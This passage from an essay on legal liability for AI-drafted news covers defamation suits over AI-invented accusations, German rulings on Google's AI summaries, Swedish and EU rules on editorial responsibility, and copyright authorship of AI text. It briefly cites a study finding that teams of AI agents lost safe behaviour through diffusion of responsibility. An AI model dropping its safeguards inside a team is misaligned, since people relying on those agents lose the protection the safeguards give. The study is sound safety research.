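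The contractor's newspaper did not know the suit was invented, and nothing in the draft was suspicious, but the newspaper would have trouble showing that the draft came from a reputable agency. A good agency employs reporters to find facts and editors to check them, and newspapers rely on it because it takes responsibility for the result. AI vendors tell their customers to evaluate the output themselves, so it is hard to see how a newspaper could reasonably rely on that output without checking it. Heavy editing would also count against the newspaper, because the text would no longer be the agency's.

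The defence could protect a newspaper that reprints an AI-written story from a real agency. The Chicago Sun-Times got its reading list from King Features, a long-established syndicator. If the list had libelled a living author instead of inventing books, the Sun-Times could have argued that it was entitled to trust its supplier. If that argument succeeded, the author would have had to pursue the syndicator and the freelancer.

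An AI system is more like an unreliable source, such as a courthouse contact who is usually right but occasionally invents a lawsuit and sounds equally sure either way. No competent editor would accuse a local business of fraud on that contact's word, especially when the court's index would settle the matter in minutes. Editors know that AI systems make things up, so an editor who doesn't check the index has been negligent. The contractor's lawyer could cite Russell and colleagues' fact-check of newspaper articles to support this argument.

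Looking up the case doesn't catch every mistake. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a hypothetical article that attributes a real drunk-driving arrest to the wrong college football player, because he has the same name as the player who was arrested. The misidentified player sues the writer, the newspaper and the AI platform. An editor who confirmed only that the arrest had happened would have missed the error. Whether that was negligent would depend on how common the name was and what else the record contained, as it would if the claim had come from a human source.

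Some newsrooms speak of AI as a colleague. When a human employee commits a wrong in the course of the job, the employer is liable, however careful it was. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), the Supreme Court reinstated a verdict against the publisher of Cleveland's Plain Dealer because its reporter Joe Eszterhas had described a widow's face and mood as if he had met her, though she was not home when he visited. The claim was for invasion of privacy, not defamation, but the jury still had to find knowing or reckless falsehood, and the reporter's knowledge was enough to make the publisher liable.

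The analogy to an employee works badly for an AI system, because an employer takes on the employee's fault and the system has no fault that a court recognises. Eszterhas knew he had not met the widow, and a reporter who invents a lawsuit knows that it is invented. When an AI system invents one, a court would have to pretend that somebody knew, or hold the newspaper liable without fault, which *Gertz* forbids.

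If the AI system is simply a tool, like a spreadsheet, the story is the newspaper's own statement, and the question is whether the newspaper used the tool with reasonable care. A newspaper that publishes crime figures from a spreadsheet with a known bug, without rechecking them, has been careless. So has one that publishes an unverified draft from a system whose supplier recommends human review. On this view, it also matters how carefully someone chose the tool and decided how many drafts each editor should approve. The company that set the quota might be negligent even if an editor with nine minutes for a story did as well as anyone could.

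Whether a court thinks of the AI system as a source or a tool matters little to a private claimant, because a careful publisher checks the allegation in both cases. The source analogy is more useful in a newsroom, since editors already know how to handle a serious claim from someone they don't trust.

If the contractor also sits on the city council and the story concerns a council contract, the contractor would probably have to prove actual malice. Knowing that AI systems make mistakes is different from seriously doubting this particular sentence. An editor who never thought about it might well win. So might the editor in the earlier version of the story, who honestly believed that a colleague had checked every case. The managing editor in that version is in a much weaker position because he or she knew that the tool invented cases and still lied about the check. That looks like the avoidance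 of the truth in *Harte-Hanks*, and the contractor could use it against the company as well. An internal memo warning staff about invented lawsuits would also be useful evidence for the contractor, even though the newspaper was right to send it.

### Walters and the journalist who checked

*Walters v. OpenAI*, the best-known American ruling on AI libel, concerned the vendor's liability. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that included an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

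Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* sets out the three grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim. One was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Georgia law requires a statement that a reader could reasonably take as describing "actual facts" about the claimant (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, had seen its warnings, and knew its training data ended before the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes, Riehl had established that the accusation was false.

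The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and argued instead that releasing a product known to hallucinate was negligent. The court said this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Negligence would not have been enough in any case, because Walters was a public figure and had to show actual malice. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he had argued that a defendant who keeps telling users its statements are unreliable must know that it is spreading falsehoods. The court instead counted OpenAI's warnings, along with its work on reducing errors, as evidence of good faith. Finally, Walters had no damages to recover because he had conceded that the output did him no actual harm.

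Riehl did not believe the accusation, and he was its only reader because he did not publish it (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*). In the contractor story, the editor published the accusation without the chatbot's warnings. The newspaper's readers had good reason to take it as fact, since people read newspapers partly so that they don't have to check court records themselves.

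The ruling on negligence helps newspapers only a little. It suggests that using a fallible system is not careless in itself, but it doesn't excuse failing to check the system's output. The contractor could also supply the evidence that Walters lacked, because newspapers, unlike chatbot companies at the time, have well-established practices for reporting lawsuits, which many retired editors could describe. Goldman worries that a company as large as OpenAI will in effect set the standard by which courts judge it.

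Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may also have real losses. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) reports that its sales dropped sharply and that former customers said Google had told them the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, when there had been no lawsuit. Wolf River is suing Google for more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, and a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota court in January 2026.

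### Munich and the readers who could have checked

A German court was much less forgiving of a vendor in May 2026. In January, someone had searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, an AI-written summary displayed above the search results, wrongly confirmed that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It went on to describe subscription traps and name changes, and advised customers not to pay unjustified bills. The system had confused the publisher with other companies.

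The publisher and a subsidiary complained twice, by lawyer's letter and through Google's online form. Google later asked for more information, and a similar overview was still appearing eight days after the letter. The Munich Regional Court then granted an interim injunction in case 26 O 869/26. LG München I (2026) treated the overviews as Google's own statements because Google had introduced the AI system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. Unlike a list of search results, the overviews also had their own wording and structure, and they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The page listed as the leading source did not mention the publisher.

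Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have discovered the truth. German courts already apply this principle when people read only the headlines on a front page. The overview was complete in itself and gave readers no particular reason to doubt it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to check every link.

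They also considered who else the publisher could have sued. The owners of the linked websites had never made the accusation, so if Google were responsible only for obvious violations, the victim of a less obvious libel might have no way to stop it. Google's freedom of expression carried less weight than usual, because an algorithm generated the opinions in the overview, and they did not express any person's conviction.

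The Georgia and Munich rulings contrast sharply, but they differ less than they appear to. The Georgia court considered what one unusually well-informed reader would have believed, while the Munich court considered ordinary people using a search engine. Walters also wanted money, which required him to prove fault, whereas the German publisher wanted Google to stop, which German law allows without fault. The Munich court therefore did not have to decide whether Google had been careless. American courts are also very reluctant to ban speech before a trial.

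The ruling is also provisional. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* reports that Google planned to appeal, saying the case concerned "specific and narrow errors". TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that Google had a month to appeal, but it was not known whether it had. In mid-October, Pfitzer's *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026) still cited the Munich decision and mentioned no ruling on appeal.

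Other German courts have split. In June a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as Google's own commercial communication, because users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds this closer to how AI search works, but the case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not reputation. In September a court in Aachen followed Munich. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google had refused to act on the doctor's complaint. According to Pfitzer, the judges remarked that Google could have found the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. The Federal Court of Justice may get to the question first through a related competition case from Hamm, where the lower court has allowed an appeal (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks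 When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026).

A newspaper would find it even harder than Google to disown an AI draft. It has less influence over the algorithm, but it chooses the subject, should read the text, and decides whether to print it. Google generates a new overview when someone enters a query, and no editor sees it first. A newspaper cannot cite that difficulty when its own editor approved the story.

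### Suits against publishers

Suits against publishers over AI-written articles are still rare, and the known examples involve the cruder publishers. MyLocalPages, an Australian website, ran some 60,000 filler articles. One was an AI tool's rewording of a News Corp story about Simone Selkirk, a Sydney lawyer accused of using fake receipts to get refunds from a department store. The original said that Selkirk would appeal after being found guilty, which the tool changed to say that Selkirk "will attraction soon after remaining uncovered responsible".

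Selkirk sued the site's owner and its director. *Sydney solicitor not defamed because article was 'gobbledygook', court told* (Neilson, 2023) reports their barrister's argument that a text so garbled could not defame anyone. The judge did not need to decide that point, because he dismissed the case on the ground that Selkirk had not proved serious harm (*Selkirk v Hocking (No 2)*, Federal Court of Australia, 2023). She had admitted multiple acts of deception, few people had seen the article, and there was no evidence that anyone thought less of her for it. The site's other defences listed in the judgment, such as fair reporting of court proceedings and public interest, are ones that any newspaper might plead.

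In October 2023 a news site called BNN ran an article about an unnamed Irish broadcaster on trial for alleged sexual misconduct, and illustrated it with a photograph of the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning. The defendant was someone else, who was later acquitted. Microsoft's MSN portal also carried the article. The Irish Times' *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (2024) reports that Fanning's lawyers asked the High Court in Dublin for permission to serve the claim on BNN in Hong Kong. According to The Journal, they suspected that an AI program for aggregating stories had malfunctioned. MediaPost's *AI Garages* says that a chatbot had paraphrased another outlet's article, and that BNN has since gone offline. Fanning is also suing Microsoft. The republication rule can help a claimant in his position, because it allows a claim against a company that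 repeated the article even if the original publisher has disappeared. Microsoft may argue that it only passed the article on. No judgment appears to have been reported.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 probably would not protect an American newspaper that published a false sentence drafted by AI. The law bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied, which is why people sue whoever wrote a libellous Facebook post and not Facebook. The newspaper could argue that the AI vendor supplied the sentence. But a content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and more than one party can qualify. The newspaper probably would, because it asked for the story, provided the records, edited the draft and published it as its own journalism.

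In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a federal appeals court held that an editor who made small changes to someone else's email before posting it had not become its co-creator. But a person had written the email independently, and the court thought immunity under Section 230 depended on whether the editor could reasonably believe its author had sent it for publication. A newspaper that orders a draft from an AI system and puts its reporter's byline on it is in a very different position, and Section 230 would not protect the printed edition.

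### The missing human contributor

Defamation law works well even when a contributor can't be sued, such as a source who has vanished or a wire agency that has gone bankrupt. Under the republication rule, the claimant can still sue whoever published the statement. The newspaper may be unable to recover its loss from the AI vendor, but that doesn't affect the claimant's case against the newspaper.

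Actual malice is harder to prove when an AI system invented the claim, because it depends on what somebody knew or doubted. A reporter who invents a bribe knows the story is false, and lawyers can question the reporter under oath. If an AI system invents the bribe, lawyers can examine the prompts and drafts but may find nobody who doubted the story. A politician would then have less protection against the AI system's invention than against the reporter's lie, even if the two articles were identical. Courts could narrow this gap by treating the decision to publish unverified AI accusations as reckless in itself. *St. Amant* gives them some support, since relying wholly on a system known to invent lawsuits is not much more defensible than relying on an anonymous call.

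MyLocalPages' rewording tool produced sentences that any reader would have noticed were wrong, but the invented fraud suit read like the real ones around it. If courts looked only for warning signs in the text, as they did in the wire-service cases, nearly every AI draft would pass. They also need to look at how the newspaper checks its drafts.

Speed therefore matters to the case too. A publisher as prolific as Quartz might argue, as the Tampa Tribune did in *Layne*, that it can't verify every story. The Florida court accepted that excuse because an established news agency had gathered the story, whereas an AI-assisted publisher may run a story when no reporter anywhere has looked at the court file.

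## Laws that make one named person answer for a publication

In American and English law, the contractor can sue several parties over one story, and a court then works out what each of them knew or should have checked. Some European press laws largely settle in advance who is responsible. Swedish law goes furthest by requiring every newspaper to name one person who answers for everything it prints and protecting nearly everyone else who worked on it.

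### Sweden's responsible editor

*The Freedom of the Press Act* (1949), part of Sweden's constitution, requires the owner of a periodical to appoint a responsible editor (chapter 5). A periodical is a printed title that is planned to appear at least four times a year. The editor must be a human being living in Sweden, so neither a company nor an AI system can hold the post. The editor formally accepts the appointment, the owner notifies a public authority, and the editor's name appears on every issue.

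The same chapter gives the responsible editor control of the contents, so that "nothing may be printed therein against his or her will". The Act voids any limits on this power that an owner writes into the editor's contract. Chapter 8 then makes the editor liable for press offences in the periodical, including defamation. Article 14 deems the liable person to have known what the periodical contained and to have allowed its publication, so a responsible editor cannot avoid liability by proving that they never read the story.

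Article 14 removes the difficulty that the actual malice rule creates for an American politician when an AI system made the story up, because a Swedish court doesn't have to find that anyone doubted the story. Knowing what a story says is different from knowing that it is false, but the Act puts the burden on the editor here too. To escape liability for defamation, the editor must show that publishing the information was justifiable, and that the information was either true or had reasonable grounds behind it. For the invented fraud suit, the editor would have to argue that a chatbot's draft was reasonable grounds for calling someone a fraud, even though the editor could have checked the court's index by phone.

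*Publications based on crimes* (Persson, 2017) explains that everyone else involved, including journalists, sources, technical staff and bookshop owners, is normally immune from liability for what the periodical publishes, except for grave crimes such as espionage and for some confidential information. The immunity also doesn't cover everything a journalist does to get a story. One Swedish journalist bought an illegal pistol to show how easy it was, locked it in a hotel safe and called the police. In 2015 the Supreme Court convicted the journalist and two editors. A parallel law applies the same system to broadcasts and to websites that hold an official publishing certificate.

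If the newspaper that libeled the contractor were Swedish, the contractor could not sue the reporter or the editor who approved the draft, unless that editor was also the responsible editor. The responsible editor would be liable even without having opened the story, whether a person or an AI system wrote the false sentence. The contractor could also claim damages from the newspaper's owner. The Act allows no other claims for damages over a printed libel, which probably rules out suing the vendor.

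The reporter on her honeymoon might have a complaint of her own. Chapter 3 makes it an offence to publish something, deliberately or through negligence, under the name of a person who is not its true author. The penalty is a fine or up to a year in prison, but prosecutors can act only if the injured person reports the offence. The drafters were surely thinking of a human true author, but the person falsely named suffers the same injury when an AI system wrote the text.

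Owners can abuse such a system by giving the post to someone expendable. Newspapers in imperial Germany employed a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", to serve the prison sentence when a court convicted the paper. Under chapter 8, article 3 of the Swedish Act, liability passes to the owner if the responsible editor "was appointed for appearance's sake" or was manifestly incapable of exercising the editor's powers. If the same is true of a deputy standing in for the responsible editor, liability returns to the responsible editor. If nobody can identify the owner, the printer is liable, and if nobody can identify the printer either, the distributor is. An owner therefore gains little by hiring a figurehead, at least if it can be proved that the editor was one.

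### Belgium and France

Article 25 of the Belgian constitution makes the author liable first. If the author is known and lives in Belgium, "neither the publisher, nor the printer, nor the distributor can be prosecuted". If not, liability moves to the publisher, then to the printer and finally to the distributor. Ombelet, Kuczerawy and Valcke (2016), in *Supervising Automated Journalists in the Newsroom*, explain that the aim was to prevent private censorship. A printer who might go to prison for a pamphlet has a strong reason to refuse it or tone it down, and the rule removes that reason when the author can be held liable instead.

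Belgian courts apply the same order to claims for damages, which matter far more in practice than prosecutions. Criminal press cases generally need a jury, and prosecutors brought only two between the Second World War and 2015.

Under France's press law of 1881, liability falls first on the publication director, the person legally in charge of the publication. If there is no director or publisher to prosecute, it falls on the author, then the printer, then those who sold or distributed the publication. Unlike in Sweden, prosecutors can also charge the author as an accomplice when they prosecute the director.

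For an AI draft, the order in which the law lists the people who can be held responsible matters a good deal. A Swedish or French court can start with a name the publisher has already supplied, but a Belgian court must first look for an author, and a human–AI pipeline may not have one. Whether there is an author is sometimes easy to decide. When Ventures Media published AI-generated articles in Belgium under the names of journalists who did not exist, there was no known author, so the publisher would have been next in line. The question is much harder when real people chose the subject, supplied the notes and edited the draft.

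### Who is the author of an automated story?

Ombelet and colleagues tried to answer this for earlier software that turned data such as match results and share prices into short articles. They distinguished four actors: the programmer who develops the software, the source that supplies the data, the editor who selects the data and supervises the output, and the publisher. One person can fill two of these roles. Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the Los Angeles Times, wrote a program called Quakebot that let him publish a report of an earthquake three minutes after it happened. He was both programmer and editor, and Ombelet and colleagues would treat him as the author.

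For harder cases, Ombelet and colleagues turned to copyright law, under which an author is a human being who made creative choices. The European Court of Justice has held that a portrait photographer can make enough such choices by deciding on the pose, lighting and background. An editor who selects the data and the questions also makes choices, but the software generates the words. Ombelet and colleagues thought it unclear whether the editor's choices are enough, so they considered both possibilities. If the editor's contribution was original enough, the editor is the author and comes first in the Belgian order of responsibility. Otherwise the article has no author, and the publisher comes first.

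Belgian employment law as it stood in 2016 could give editors an odd incentive to contribute as little as possible to a story. An employee who made an ordinary, one-off mistake at work was not personally liable for it, and the employer paid. But the Constitutional Court had held that journalists acting as authors did not have this protection. An editor who chose a story's angle and reshaped it might therefore be personally liable for it, while the publisher would pay if a colleague had only pressed a button and approved the result.

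Copyright is also a poor guide to who is responsible for a false fact. It protects how someone expresses a fact, but anyone may use the fact itself. The editor of the contractor story rewrote its sentences and might well count as the author of the wording, but this has little to do with where the fraud suit came from or whose job it was to check.

Ombelet and colleagues argued that a publisher should assign a person, most likely the editor, to check the data before its software uses it and to remove anything inaccurate or biased. They drew an analogy with *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a news portal could be liable for its readers' defamatory comments, even though it had removed them after a complaint. If removing a stranger's comment was not enough, they reasoned, a publisher could hardly expect to escape liability by deleting an article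 that its own software had written. They also recommended telling readers which items software had written and, as an extra precaution, letting readers flag errors. If publishers began using the software for more humanlike pieces, they added, someone would have to fact-check the finished articles too.

Checking the data made sense for software whose mistakes came mainly from errors in the data, such as a wrong football score in a table. A language model can receive accurate records and still invent a lawsuit. The court records in the contractor story contained no errors, so an editor could have checked them all before the AI system received them and still printed the libel. Ombelet and colleagues did consider software that turned good data into bad text, and thought the developer should be liable if its own fault had caused the damage. That could give a Belgian contractor a claim against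 the vendor, but the vendor would point to its warnings that customers must check the output, as OpenAI did successfully in *Walters*.

### The European labelling rule and its exception

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required publishers to label text that an AI system has generated or manipulated if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A publisher can leave out the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit.

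Article 50(4) doesn't determine who pays for a libel. But it makes the ability to name a responsible party valuable to publishers, because most of them would rather not label their stories. (How readers react to such labels is a separate matter.)

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the Commission's reading of the rule, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it with authority. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and the courts, so a report of a fraud suit against a local contractor would very probably qualify, but an AI-generated fantasy novel would not. The duty to label falls on the "deployer", the organisation under whose authority people use the AI system. Journalists working under a newspaper's instructions are not separate deployers, so any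 fine goes to the newspaper and not to them. The newspaper remains the deployer even if a freelancer operates the system on its behalf and under its control.

This leaves a gap for content that a newspaper buys from a supplier. A company is not a deployer if it only distributes other people's AI-generated content and has no authority over how they used AI. A European newspaper in the Sun-Times's position could plausibly argue that the supplier was responsible for labelling.

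The guidelines define human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, which must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible person, such as an editor-in-chief, actually uses their authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting grammar does not count, and neither does having a policy, approving the text after a quick look, or asking a second AI system to review the first one's work.

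The publisher also loses the exception, and must label the text, if an AI system makes substantive changes after a person has signed off. This is a sensible precaution because the models in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment changed the meaning of essays when asked only to fix the grammar. A newspaper that uses AI to shorten approved stories for its app would need someone to check the shortened versions too.

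The editor of the contractor story polished the prose and approved it without looking up the case. On the Commission's reading, that was not a review, so the newspaper should have labelled the story. A label would have done little for the contractor's reputation, but its absence might help the contractor in court, because it implies that somebody checked the facts. If nobody did, the newspaper broke the labelling rule. Otherwise, it has to explain why it reported a fraud suit that the check should have shown did not exist.

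### How much proof of review?

The second condition, editorial responsibility, is much looser than the Swedish rule. The European Commission accepts an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company, as long as it has ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The responsible party's identity and contact details should be easy to find, but listing them in a website's terms and conditions is enough. A contractor with a complaint would have an address to write to, though it might belong to a legal department rather than to someone who could have stopped the story.

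In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out how to show compliance. According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), signatories commit to having policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to making sure that somebody holds editorial responsibility. Media companies already bound by professional standards and media law can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

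Other signatories must record the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, along with an overview of the staff and procedures they devote to review. They do not have to record who reviewed which article, so a signatory could meet these requirements and still be unable to tell an investigator who, if anyone, had looked up a particular lawsuit.

There are decent reasons not to require a log of every review. It would burden small publishers, and a detailed record of how a journalist verified a story could expose a source. The staffing overview is also useful. If it lists one reviewer for 52 articles a day, the figure Waugh counted at Quartz, a regulator can tell without reading the articles that nobody is checking them properly. But an overview can't show that a reviewer who had plenty of time approved everything without checking it.

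The European Commission (2026) listed 219 signatories to the section on labelling by 18 November. They include advertising agencies, software companies, the National Bank of Romania and a few news outlets, such as 15min and Delfi in Lithuania. News publishers may see little point in signing a code under which they would mostly keep their existing procedures. Those that don't sign still have to show that they comply, and according to the guidelines, authorities will probably ask them for more information.

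### Figureheads and token reviewers

The best argument for naming one person is that it places liability on someone with the power to change how stories are produced. At a paper organised like Cleveland.com, a reporter who must file four stories a day has little say over whether AI drafts them. Under Swedish law, liability would fall instead on the responsible editor, who can refuse the drafts, slow the pipeline down or switch it off. Because the contractor can also claim damages from the owner, an owner who leaves the newsroom with too few staff to check its stories may have to pay for the resulting errors. The contractor can find the right defendant by reading the name printed in the newspaper, without working out who prompted, edited and approved what.

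Naming someone may also prevent errors. With the fake summer reading list, everyone could leave the checking to somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams of AI agents did not reliably keep the safe behaviour the same models showed alone, and that diffusion of responsibility appeared to be one reason. Designating one agent as safety lead, combined with a shared document of safety requirements, helped to restore that behaviour.

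This is only suggestive for people, because the team tested just Anthropic's Claude models, and an AI agent with the title of safety lead can't lose a salary or go to prison. If the title alone made the agent more careful, a newsroom might get some of the same benefit by telling one person that checking is their job. But a person who could also be sued might check harder, or might avoid putting their doubts in writing. Newspaper owners also sometimes have a reason to choose a useless lead, which nobody in an experiment has.

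The Swedish system has drawbacks even when the editor is genuine. Article 14 deems the responsible editor to have known the contents, even though everyone involved may know that this is untrue. An editor who hired good people and gave them time to check can still be convicted over a sentence that a subordinate let through. This can be defensible as a rule about liability, since someone who accepts the post accepts its risk, but a conviction doesn't establish that the editor deserves blame. Readers who see only the conviction may not make that distinction, and people tend to blame whichever human was closest to a machine's mistake. Because everyone else is immune, a reviewer also has one less reason to look up the lawsuit, although the newspaper can still discipline a careless reviewer.

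AI also makes the rule about figureheads harder to apply. A *Sitzredakteur* with no say in the paper is an easy case. A harder one is a Swedish owner who appoints an experienced journalist with full powers, then has an AI system produce 400 stories a day. The editor can stop any story but can't know which ones to stop. A court could find such an editor manifestly incapable of exercising the powers and pass liability to the owner. It could equally hold that the editor of a large daily has never read every line, and that an editor who can't supervise 400 stories should print 40. The second answer is harsh, but it is fair as long as the editor can cut the number without losing the job. The Act voids any restriction on the editor's power over the contents, but it leaves the appointment to the owner.

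The token reviewer is a bigger worry under Article 50(4), because the exception for human review requires knowledge and judgement but not authority. A publisher could give the job to a former court reporter who knows how to check a story about a lawsuit, allow nine minutes per story, and let someone else decide what to print. The publisher would pay any fine for a missing label, but the reviewer, having approved the draft, would be the easiest person to dismiss. Regulators could discourage this by applying something like the Swedish test for figureheads to reviewers, so that approval would not count as review if the person had no time to check the facts or no power to hold the story. The guidelines already exclude "cursory editorial approval", so this would not require a new law, but inspectors would need to ask how many stories the reviewer had that day.

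## How joint authors share credit and blame

In Sweden, a newspaper's responsible editor is legally responsible for every story it publishes but doesn't own the stories. Copyright first belongs to a work's authors, and when several people have contributed, a court may have to decide which of them count as authors. A joint author can claim a share of the income, so these disputes usually reach court after a work has made money.

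### Three disputes over who was an author

In 1986 the actress Clarice Taylor persuaded the playwright Alice Childress to write a play about the comedian Jackie "Moms" Mabley in six weeks. Taylor interviewed Mabley's friends and family, collected her jokes, and suggested scenes and characters, such as a pianist. Childress wrote the dialogue and devised the structure. After they fell out, Taylor claimed to be a joint author. The Second Circuit rejected her claim in *Childress v. Taylor* (1991), which set two requirements for joint authorship that American courts still use.

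Each joint author must contribute something that copyright could protect on its own, which rules out facts and ideas. The judges found this point "troublesome", since a good play can come from one person's idea and another's words, but they reasoned that people who contribute only ideas can protect themselves by contract. With editors in mind, the judges also required both parties to have thought of themselves as joint authors when they did the work. An editor may add original sentences to a draft, and the writer may welcome them, but "very few editors and even fewer writers" expect the editor to own half of the result.

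Jefri Aalmuhammed contributed more than most editors do. He was an expert on Malcolm X whom Denzel Washington brought onto the set of Spike Lee's film. By his account he rewrote dialogue, created at least two scenes, directed actors and edited parts of the film. The credits called him an "Islamic Technical Consultant". In the Ninth Circuit's *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), the judges accepted that some of his passages could qualify for copyright, but they held that he was not an author of the film. They looked at who controlled the work, whether the parties had shown outwardly that they meant to be co-authors, and whether the audience's enjoyment depended on both contributions in a way that nobody could separate. Control would often matter most, and Lee was free to reject anything Aalmuhammed suggested. (Aalmuhammed could still pursue payment for the value of his work.)

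English courts are more willing to recognise a junior collaborator as a joint author. The opera singer Julia Kogan said that she and the screenwriter Nicholas Martin, her partner at the time, had developed the film *Florence Foster Jenkins* together. Martin said that he "wrote every word", and a judge declared him the sole author, but the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial in *Martin v Kogan* (2019). It held that joint authorship has four elements: collaboration, authorship, contribution, and contributions that are not distinct from each other. Corrections and criticism are not enough for collaboration, as the National Law Review notes, but English law does not require the parties to have intended joint authorship.

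Kogan won the retrial in 2021. According to Wiggin's *High Court finds that the screenplay for the film, Florence Foster Jenkins*, the judge found that her understanding of music had shaped the main characters throughout, even where nobody could point to a line she had written. Martin's final say over the script did not defeat her claim, though it would have counted heavily against her in California. The judge set her share at 20% because Martin had done far more of the work.

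### What an editor owns in an AI draft

An AI system and its editor can't be joint authors under any of these tests, because each test requires at least two authors and the law recognises only the editor as one. In the leading American case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author. A federal appeals court in Washington held in March 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges observed that the Act assumes authors have lifespans, heirs and intentions. They cited the definition of a joint work as an example, since a machine doesn't intend to merge its contribution with anyone's. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

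An editor normally defers to the writer, as the judges in *Childress* expected. When an editor reworks an AI draft, there is no writer to defer to, but the writer's share doesn't pass to the editor, so nobody owns it.

In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not make the user an author for copyright purposes, at least with the systems then available, because prompts convey ideas and leave their expression to the system. One of its examples was a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt had asked for all of that, but it hadn't mentioned the cat's breed or pose, or the human hand that appeared holding the newspaper. Rewriting the prompt many times doesn't make the user an author, and neither does picking the best result and adopting it, although adopting a text can make it the signer's own statement.

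The U.S. Copyright Office will protect human work that remains visible in the result. Editors can own sentences they rewrote creatively enough, as well as an original selection or arrangement of AI-generated passages. In 2024 the Office registered Elisa Shupe's AI-assisted novel for its selection and arrangement, which protects how Shupe put the text together but not the individual AI-written sentences. If an AI system edits a person's draft, the human expression that remains is still protected. Applicants must disclaim AI-generated material that is more than trivial.

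The power to strike out any sentence doesn't make an editor the author of the whole text. Lee had that kind of final say over Aalmuhammed, but the court in *Aalmuhammed* used control to choose among people who had all contributed to a film. It didn't hold that control could make someone the author of another person's sentences. *What Makes Creation Human?* reaches a similar result from philosophy. On its account, authorship depends on whether a person's own reasons change how the work develops, and a person can enter many prompts and make the final selection while staying within the possibilities that the system offers. An editor who scraps the AI's opening because the real story is the council's failure to vet the contractor would pass that test, but one who only tidies the grammar would not.

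*Thaler* left open the harder cases involving human contribution, because Thaler had disclaimed any. Jason Allen, who says he used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture, sued the Copyright Office in Colorado to have his authorship recognised. Courts elsewhere may be more willing to recognise users as authors. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court accepted a user as the author of an AI-generated picture because of the choices he had made in his prompts and settings. Since 1988 English law has had a separate rule for computer-generated works with no human author. It treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, though the government consulted in 2024 on abolishing it.

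Courts can still use the joint-authorship tests to decide which people in a pipeline count as authors. Suppose a freelance reporter gathers the facts for a story and a freelance editor turns them into prose with an AI system's help. (Employers usually own what staff journalists write.) In America the reporter's position resembles that of Taylor, who supplied research and got no share of the copyright. In England the reporter could argue, as Kogan did, that it is never enough to ask who did the writing, but would need to have shaped the story as well as supplied facts. The editor can claim the rewriting in either country. Most of the wording may have no owner, so there may be little copyright for them to dispute.

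### Why journals refuse AI authors

Scientific authorship is meant to carry responsibility as well as credit. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four criteria that every author must meet, though guest authors in medicine are listed without meeting them all. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, for instance to its conception or design; drafted the paper or reviewed its intellectual content; approved the final version; and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved.

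In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues wrote that a language model could arguably meet the authorship criteria on contributing and drafting. A model can also produce the words "I approve", but those words don't bind anyone, and the model cannot be accountable. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, took the same view that year, saying that AI tools cannot be authors because "they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". COPE allows people to use these tools if they say how.

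The philosopher Neil Levy thinks this reason proves too much. The argument that Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, makes against COPE runs roughly as follows:

1. Taking responsibility for a paper means being answerable for it: being able to assert its conclusions and stand behind them as the product of reliable methods.
2. AI systems cannot do that.
3. Many human co-authors cannot do it either. The person who analysed the data may hardly understand the hypothesis, and in some large collaborations nobody understands the whole paper.
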